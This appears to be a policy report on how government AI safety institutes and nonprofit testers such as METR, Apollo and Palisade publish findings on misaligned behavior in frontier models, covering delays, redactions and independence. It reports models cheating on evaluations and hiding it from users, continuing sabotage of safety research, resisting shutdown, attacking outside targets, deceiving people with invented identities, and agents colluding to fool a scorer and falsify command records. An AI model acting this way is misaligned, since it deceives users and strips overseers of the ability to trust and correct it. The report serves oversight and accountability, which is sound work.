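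## How much of what the institutes learn about misalignment is published?

Outsiders can't tell what share of the institutes' findings on misalignment is published, because they can count only the published ones. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. By the end of that year, it had published results on misaligned behavior for only three named models, all Anthropic's. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published no such results for a named model. These totals probably exaggerate how much goes unpublished, because many of the tests concerned hacking or weapons and may not have covered misalignment. Neither institute has said how many of its tests covered it.

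UK AISI has become much more open since then. Its list of posts includes seven from November 2025 to October 2026 about misaligned behavior in named models, and none from the two years before. But people who use a model need to know about that particular model, preferably before its developer replaces it.

### Ten flagship releases

The table covers ten releases since mid-2025. "None known" means neither institute has a public finding on how that model misbehaves, though the developer's own documents may contain one. The delay runs from the model's release to each known publication, so an earlier passage in a system card would shorten some delays.

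| Model | Released | Known state testers | Who published a finding on misaligned behavior | Length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Unknown | None known | – | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | AISI, CAISI | AISI | Full paper | Nearly 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI unknown | None known | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI unknown | AISI | Blog post, then full paper | 2 days, then about 4 months |
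| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, limited release) | April 2026 | AISI, CAISI | AISI | Blog post | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | AISI, CAISI | OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.6, then AISI | A few figures, then blog post | About 11 weeks, then 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | AISI, CAISI | Anthropic's card, then AISI | About five pages, then incident report | Same day, then 8 weeks |
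| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | AISI; CAISI unknown | OpenAI's card, then AISI | Ten paragraphs, then blog post | Same day, then 12 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Unknown; AISI had no early access to Mythos 5.1 | None known | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | AISI; CAISI unknown | OpenAI's card, then AISI | About a page, then blog post | Same day, then 25 days |

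Seven of the ten releases have a published finding, and all seven are from OpenAI or Anthropic. CAISI tested at least four of the ten and published nothing about misaligned behavior in any of them.

The gap is most surprising for Google, because AISI tested Gemini 3 before its release and has a research partnership with the company. Järviniemi and colleagues included Google models among the 23 in their propensity study, but they measured what makes models misbehave more or less rather than reporting on each release. The public doesn't know whether AISI has tested xAI's models at all, because Narayan declined to tell Parliament in January 2026.

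Technical obstacles probably don't explain these gaps. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran simulations meant to elicit misaligned behavior in its own models and in competitors' models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Anthropic presumably had no more access to those two than any other customer. Readers have good reason to be wary of a developer's findings about its rivals' models, so a state tester's results would be especially useful.

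The delays have shortened. When Souly and colleagues published their results for GPT-5, OpenAI had already released several successors. For the big releases since June 2026 that AISI tested early, the first findings came out on release day. But they appeared in system cards, which the developers write.

### What each kind of publication leaves out

A full report gives readers the most information. Souly and colleagues describe their scenarios, their automated grader's mistakes and why a clean result proves little. AISI's technical report on the July incident is similarly detailed. The main drawback of a full report is the time it takes to write.

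AISI's blog posts come out faster and still name the models. Its post on the second round of sabotage tests gives separate rates for four Claude models, so a reader can see that Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.7. The post on cheating gives separate rates for five models but leaves out the tasks and the records of what the models did. Readers can therefore compare the models but can't check whether AISI judged a doubtful case fairly.

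#### A passage in a system card

A passage in a system card can reach users on the day a model is released, but it is usually short, and the developer decides where it goes and what surrounds it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research. AISI found no confirmed sabotage and no refusals. When another model had already begun the sabotage, GPT-5.6 Sol continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about the sabotage but didn't disclose it to the user.

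OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, though a figure of 76% requires at least 17 cases. The card also contains no examples of the sabotage. AISI's own posts on these tests cover only Claude models, so the card is the main public source for the results.

OpenAI did include some unflattering findings. In tasks where AISI told the model to aim for impossibly good scores, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its reasoning, it often described its methods as cheating, but it then played them down or left them out when it reported to the user.

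Still, the card shows an improvement that doesn't appear in AISI's own figures. According to the card, AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12% of hacking tests, down from 15% for GPT-5.5. In the figures AISI published 12 days later, which The Decoder reported, the rate rose slightly, from 11.4% for GPT-5.5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither gap is large enough to mean much if the number of runs was similar. AISI may have improved its method of detecting cheating in the meantime, or counted different runs, but neither publication explains the difference.

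OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises a similar problem. AISI had simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the card, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, much as Mythos 5 had done in July.

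OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this on the day of release. But it writes in the card's overview that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", and the section on AISI's tests doesn't compare Astra with earlier models. AISI published that comparison 25 days later and found that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI was relying on other evidence, including a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra got 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. AISI may also have finished its comparison after the card came out. But customers who relied on the card in those first weeks didn't have the comparison.

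#### Whose words are they?

OpenAI mostly paraphrases AISI's findings, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quotes AISI's text at length in the sections on hacking and safeguards, with the models' names inserted in brackets. Quoting makes it harder for Anthropic to soften a conclusion without anyone noticing, though it doesn't show whether AISI had to leave anything out.

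OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 labels its account of METR's tests as "OpenAI's summary" and links to the nonprofit's full report. The sections on AISI have neither. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on the model needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. There is no equivalent public statement about who approved the passages on AISI's work.

#### Results without names

Pooled or anonymous results hide the most from a model's users. When AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that outsiders didn't know which models these were or whether AISI had tested the latest versions, and a BBC editor soon publicly guessed which products AISI hadn't tested. Some of the five gave harmful answers even when nobody had seriously tried to get around their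 safeguards, and users couldn't find out whether the model they were using was one of these.

All five models were already publicly available, so AISI wasn't keeping an upcoming product secret. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with developers whose cooperation it needed, but that is only a guess.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pooled two years of results from more than 30 systems. AISI said it aimed to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers. On loss of control, it reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that models could sometimes sandbag when told to. It had no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously.

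An average across models is useful to a government that wants to know how fast the technology is changing, but much less useful to a company choosing a coding agent, because it can hide one unusually bad model. A statement that AISI has seen no spontaneous sandbagging is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 30 systems AISI checked for it.

### Does CAISI's work appear in the cards?

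Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit AISI with several vulnerabilities but CAISI with none. The cards support this. OpenAI's never mentions CAISI, and the contents list of Anthropic's has four sections on AISI's tests but none on CAISI's. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before GPT-5.6's launch, often within hours. For Fable 5, AISI's staff needed a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

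These vulnerabilities are in safeguards, but the pattern is the same for misalignment. Two of AISI's four sections in Anthropic's card are part of the alignment assessment, and OpenAI's card has separate sections on AISI's tests for sabotage and on how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving.

CAISI can find such flaws, since it found two in OpenAI's systems in 2025. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the model went offline on 12 June, which may have been too late for the results to appear in a card dated 9 June. CAISI may also report its findings privately or in classified form. Whatever the reason, the cards don't replace the publications that CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop.

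### Which reasons for secrecy apply to misalignment?

The most obvious reason to withhold a result is that it could help someone do harm. AISI kept the details of its high-risk tasks out of the *Trends Report* to prevent misuse, which is sensible for a test about viruses. This reason rarely applies to misaligned behavior. OpenAI has itself reported that during AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and tried to get around limits on account recovery and on the number of requests.

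Methods of evading oversight are an exception. AISI has a team that tries to get past the monitors AI companies use on their own systems, and a full account of what worked would help someone with bad intentions. AISI could still publish how often the team succeeded.

The British government also cites commercial sensitivity. The design of a company's monitors and a model's full reasoning text are trade secrets, and competitors could use the reasoning text to train their own models. But customers can try to measure a released model's rate of deception themselves, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the rate, though it is a good reason to leave out quotations from the reasoning.

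The concern that tests lose their value once they are public applies more strongly to misalignment than to the other risks. A model that has seen a scenario during training may behave well because it recognizes the scenario. OpenAI recommends similar caution in its system cards when a model reasons about how it will be graded, because its behavior in the test may be misleading. Models can also learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in one of its own test environments. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

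AISI has good reason to keep some scenarios private, but it can still publish the results, as it did when it released its cheating rates without the tasks. Withholding the tasks makes the rates harder for outsiders to check, but that is a much smaller drawback than never publishing the rates.

Finally, developers may need time to fix a fault. Security researchers routinely wait before revealing a flaw, because attackers would otherwise exploit it before it was fixed. This is a good reason to delay publishing jailbreaks, and before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported.

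Misaligned behavior often puts the model's own users at risk, and a warning lets them check an agent's work or stop giving it access to important files. OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, especially on long tasks. Retraining a model can also take months, and by then many customers may have moved to its successor. It seems reasonable to delay publication by a few weeks so that the developer can correct errors and the tester can run follow-up experiments. The wait of nearly eight months for the GPT-5 results is harder to justify on these grounds, although AISI may have needed the time to finish the paper.

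Published reports of misbehavior can also change how a developer judges its own models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in hacking tests. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5 four weeks before the release.

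## Are nonprofits and contractors more independent, and do their results agree with the state's?

Nonprofits and commercial firms test many of the same models as the institutes. No minister or cabinet secretary can order them to stop, but they need a developer's permission to test anything an ordinary customer can't see. METR has published more about such arrangements than any other nonprofit. It has disclosed more about the terms of its access, which are often unflattering, than AISI or CAISI has about theirs.

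### The other testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spun out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, at the end of 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents and publishes the evidence. Donors committed about $71m to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Some of that may be for later years, but the total is not far below AISI's annual budget and is almost five times CAISI's.

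METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large numbers of free tokens. AISI is also one of its donors, which matters because AISI intended METR to carry out an independent review of the July 2026 incident.

Apollo Research began in London in 2023 as a project of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, with early money from donors who worry about AI risk. It specializes in testing for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release and have often included its findings in their system cards.

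Palisade Research, a nonprofit in California, builds demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior to show policymakers and the public. It has done its best-known work on released models, using ordinary paid access. It therefore has the least information of the three, but no developer can delay its reports.

Among commercial testers, the security firm Irregular sells its services to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised $80m from investors in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names a newer entrant, the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Anthropic says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture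 staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers adopt the product it evaluates.

The table compares these testers with the institutes on the five tests of credibility.

| Tester | Competence | Independence | Access to closed models | Freedom to publish | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical experts | Part of government, taxpayers' money | By agreement, varies by model | Ministers could block a report; developers' rights unknown | Some studies |
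| CAISI | Small staff, well regarded | Part of government, taxpayers' money | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced | Officials reportedly halted reports | Mostly for Chinese models |
| METR | Long record of testing agents | Nonprofit, donors | Varies, recently very deep at Anthropic | Developers can remove non-public information | Partly |
| Apollo | Specialist in scheming | Began under a nonprofit, with donors' money | Early versions of some models | Partly through developers' system cards | Partly |
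| Palisade | Specialist in demonstrations | Nonprofit, donors | Mostly none beyond a customer's | No developer's consent needed | Yes, while the models remain available |
| Irregular | Specialist in hacking | Company, with developers among its customers | By contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Irregular has the same conflict of interest that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat, where each plant paid its own auditor. The comparison is not exact, because a developer that hires a security firm usually wants to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does. But a developer has much less reason to want a public finding that its model deceives customers, so the Gujarat evidence should worry people most when a test looks for that kind of behavior.

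Nonprofits sometimes get more access to models than the government institutes do. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In September 2026, METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out, while AISI had reportedly not received the model. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

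Such access depends on a tester keeping secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. But in August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

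### Do these groups find danger because they are looking for it?

The founders of a group meant to prevent an AI catastrophe already think one is likely enough to justify the effort, and so do many of their donors. A frightening result brings press coverage, invitations to testify and perhaps the next grant, while a study that finds nothing attracts little attention. The researchers invent the scenario, can rework it until the model misbehaves, and choose which transcripts to show reporters. The published record can therefore make AI look more dangerous than it is, even if every researcher is honest.

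METR's and Palisade's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money to work on threats to humanity's future. Much of that money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned about AI for years. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, so not all of his interests favor alarming reports about AI companies. METR's other donors are more varied and include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

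#### "Lessons from a Chimp"

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and other researchers at AISI, makes a more careful version of this criticism. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The scientists who raised the chimpanzees were fond of them and hoped to see language. They reported striking moments, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

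Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the work on scheming:

- It relied too much on anecdotes, in which one memorable transcript stood in for a measured rate.
- Many studies had no clear hypothesis or control condition, so nobody could tell what had caused the behavior.
- Researchers had no settled theory of what scheming was or what would count as evidence against it.
- They described models with words such as "pretend" and "want", which assume that the model has intentions.

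They also noted that a small, close-knit group had written many of the papers, and that most of its members already expected very powerful and dangerous AI. They wanted better experiments, and did not argue that scheming was impossible or that research on it should stop.

In 2025 Palisade gave models math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Many people took this as a sign that the model wanted to survive.

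Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment. When they told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math problems, the resistance disappeared. The models they tested had apparently been trying to finish the job under conflicting orders. Palisade ran further versions with clearer instructions, and some models still sometimes resisted, so conflicting orders may not explain every case.

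This episode supports the criticism that a worried tester can overinterpret a result. But the correction came within weeks, because Palisade had used released models and published enough for a skeptic to repeat the test. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in models looking safe, but that also mattered little, because anyone could repeat its version of the test.

#### Replies to the charge

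In 2024 Apollo told several models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some of the models disabled oversight or lied about what they had done. Some still schemed occasionally when Apollo left out the forceful instruction. Apollo claimed that the models were capable of scheming, which a contrived scenario can show, but the rates of scheming in these tests don't predict how often it would happen in an office.

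AISI builds such scenarios too. For the sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues chose research topics that had already provoked unusual behavior in earlier conversations with two Claude models. The model running the simulation could also rewind a conversation and try another approach if the tested model refused or mentioned a test. A nonprofit that did this could be accused of trying until something went wrong. AISI found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models, so a test designed to provoke bad behavior doesn't always lead to an alarming report.

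Nonprofits have also published reassuring results, which go against their presumed bias toward finding danger. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that a new training method had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13% to 0.4%, though they cautioned that the model had also become more likely to recognize a test. METR has repeatedly agreed with developers that the current risk of catastrophe is low.

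Two incidents in July 2026 also weakened the idea that agents misbehave only when someone scripts it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and AISI's test agents deceived a software maintainer, though neither organization had designed its test to produce such behavior. But both incidents began in hacking tests, some with impossible tasks, so they are still poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

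*Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes work by developers as well as nonprofits, so it is better read as advice on method than as a reason to prefer state testers. AISI's later propensity study followed much of that advice by varying one feature at a time and avoiding the word "misaligned", and a nonprofit could do the same.

Donors probably influence which questions a group asks more than what answers it reaches. According to its page, METR was set up to find out whether humanity might lose control of AI, and a donor with no interest in that question would fund something else. As a result, nonprofits may do a lot of careful work on rare, extreme dangers and much less on everyday faults, such as an agent misreporting how many invoices it has processed.

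### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation tested whether a nonprofit could examine a developer's worst public failure without becoming part of its public relations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the findings on 26 August.

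The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents they were supposed to be isolated from. One agent started leaving messages by creating folders in the store.

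About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret string, or flag, that proved success on any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

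Agents had also learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification, all of it on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed. This may be the study's most worrying result for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their records, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to want it publicized.

#### How independent was it?

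OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing credits but did not pay for the work. It set the dates the researchers could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Fortune (2026) describes the scope as 7–13 July. The study excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's response, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not vouch for it.

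The agreement allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flagged in the text.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR needs "strong working relationships with companies", and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They wrote that these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their conclusions.

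Few testers admit to such compromises, and AISI has published nothing similar about its own dealings with developers. METR's admission doesn't show that it is less independent than AISI. AISI needs developers' goodwill for much the same reasons, and its staff may well make the same compromises without disclosing them.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI's models to analyze the evidence, because three people could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts in the time available. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the incident, and found that the AI analyses sometimes understated how deceptive the agents had been. The researchers could not access the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

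When the researchers complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts. It also invited them back twice, adding four days on its premises to the two it had planned. Their account of the attack is therefore fairly reliable for the week they studied, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's agents had behaved in similar ways before or elsewhere.

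### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large investigation had more time and deeper access, but the public saw less of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

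METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines many test scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

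According to the opening note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up its competitors. That reason is plausible here because the study was about how a company makes faster progress, but it would be much less plausible for a study of whether a model lies.

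METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated OpenAI, had argued in a personal essay that the field can't develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment" (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Readers of METR's report on Anthropic still have to rely on a fair amount of it.

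#### Criticism of the company that gave access

METR criticized Anthropic despite the redactions. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

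The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because a doubling was significant under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, writing that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much more access three months later.

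METR's agreements with developers varied a good deal in 2026, as its own disclosures show:

| Published | Subject | What the developer could do | What it did, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Withhold approval; legally block some conclusions | Reviewed the post; METR made no changes it thought problematic |
| 26 August | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Remove any non-public information | Limited word-for-word reasoning to 30 excerpts and removed some figures |
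| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing; METR made minor edits |
| 5 November | Speed of research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had its strongest formal power over the October review but redacted nothing, while in November it had less power and used it heavily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. The sensitivity of the subject seems to have mattered more than the wording of the contract. A developer may also never need to use its veto if the tester avoids writing anything the developer is likely to block.

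METR has disclosed that it accepted veto clauses. No comparable list exists for AISI or CAISI, so readers don't know whether the institutes have accepted any.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: the same fault, different numbers

If motives badly distorted results, METR and the institutes should disagree about the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test case because METR and AISI both tested it for OpenAI before release. Each later published its own account, and both found that the model cheated.

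METR was trying to measure the model's ability, using a figure called the 50% time horizon. It collects software tasks that take a skilled person anything from a few minutes to about a day, records how often the model completes them, and fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time.

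METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one case the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission so that it would reveal information about the hidden tests METR used for grading. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat such runs in three ways, and the estimate swung wildly between them:

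| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is almost meaningless. The estimate swings so much because few tasks are long enough to determine the far end of the curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of eight hours. If accepting disputed runs raises the second figure to 70%, the curve becomes much flatter and doesn't fall to 50% until about 210 hours.

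METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual method put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while counting the cheating as success raised the estimate more than tenfold. METR could have led with the 270-hour figure if it had wanted to frighten people, but it used other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond its rivals' and that the model could not fully automate AI research.

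AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12.6% of its hacking runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.4, but METR ranked Sol as the worst cheat among the public models it tested. This disagreement is weak because the gap between the two models in AISI's study was too small to mean much. The two organizations also used different tasks and instructions, and METR believes the wording of both can affect the cheating rate. METR's summary gives no overall percentage, so nobody can compare its rate with AISI's.

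The testers' different purposes explain the difference better than access does, since both could read the model's full chain of thought. AISI was counting cheating attempts over hundreds of runs, so an attempt caught by a reviewer just added to the count. METR was estimating whether the model could finish a few long tasks, so every disputed run made its estimate less reliable. AISI itself cited METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of cheating undermining a test. It says its staff read transcripts by hand for its own published capability tests and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has inflated those results through undetected cheating.

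The two groups also drew different lessons. In this case AISI, the government institute, sounded more alarmed than METR, even though METR is a nonprofit whose donors worry about AI. AISI warned that cheating might become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch something worse. METR added that it would worry more if a later model looked much better behaved, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior.

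AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and found that it never began sabotage and rarely continued it. METR did not test this because it considered the model's ability the more important limit on the danger for now, so its summary neither supports nor contradicts AISI's finding. METR also took the unusual step of warning readers not to treat its own evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR remained free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

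### Two Claude models

AISI and Apollo both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 around the time of its release in September 2025. AISI found no sabotage of safety research but many refusals. Apollo, whose results Anthropic published in the model's system card, found that an early version deceived people less often than Claude Opus 4.1 in the same tests. Neither group was confident that the good behavior was genuine, because the model often suspected it was being tested.

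They disagreed about how often that happened. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, but in 26.5% of AISI's without reasoning and 36.3% with it. AISI had worked hard to make its simulation resemble a real coding job, and 74% of the time Sonnet 4.5 judged the result less test-like than the standard version of the same tool. Apollo tested an earlier version of the model, in scenarios that covered several kinds of deception. These differences are enough to explain the gap, and neither group gained anything obvious from a higher or lower figure.

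Apollo and AISI differed more over Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo examined early versions shortly before the model's release in February 2026, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. AISI did report numbers when it published its results in April. Opus 4.6 never began sabotage in AISI's scenarios, but in 3% of cases it continued sabotage that another model had started.

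AISI had the same problem as Apollo, since Opus 4.6 could tell AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked. AISI reported its clean result with that caveat, while Apollo decided that such a result would not be worth reporting. Apollo also had much less time. If Apollo had mainly wanted alarming material, it could have published its strangest transcripts and let readers draw their own conclusions.

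METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, and found that Anthropic had, on the whole, presented its evidence clearly. That suggests Anthropic was honest about its findings. But METR didn't run new tests, so its review doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 behaved well in AISI's scenarios only because it recognized them.

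## What would protect a state tester's independence?

METR can turn down a developer's terms or tell the public about them. AISI and CAISI need protection mostly from their own governments. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed giving a state tester its own statute, more distance from ministers, a legal right to test models, or outside assessors to check its work. The institutes could also make some useful changes without new legislation.

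### A law for CAISI

The most advanced bill to put CAISI into law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text of 16 June, which the committee later amended, had these main terms:

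- The center would stay inside NIST, and the commerce secretary would appoint its director.
- It would evaluate both American AI systems and those of foreign adversaries.
- The director could publish these evaluations but would not have to.
- The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- Congress would authorize $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, though the law itself would expire after five years.

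Under such a law, a president could not legally abolish the center by announcement or remove American models from its duties. The law would also give the director a right to attend discussions like the one about Mythos and Fable, in which CAISI had little say. Transformer argued that a law would help protect the center from political influence and that the added stability might attract more talent.

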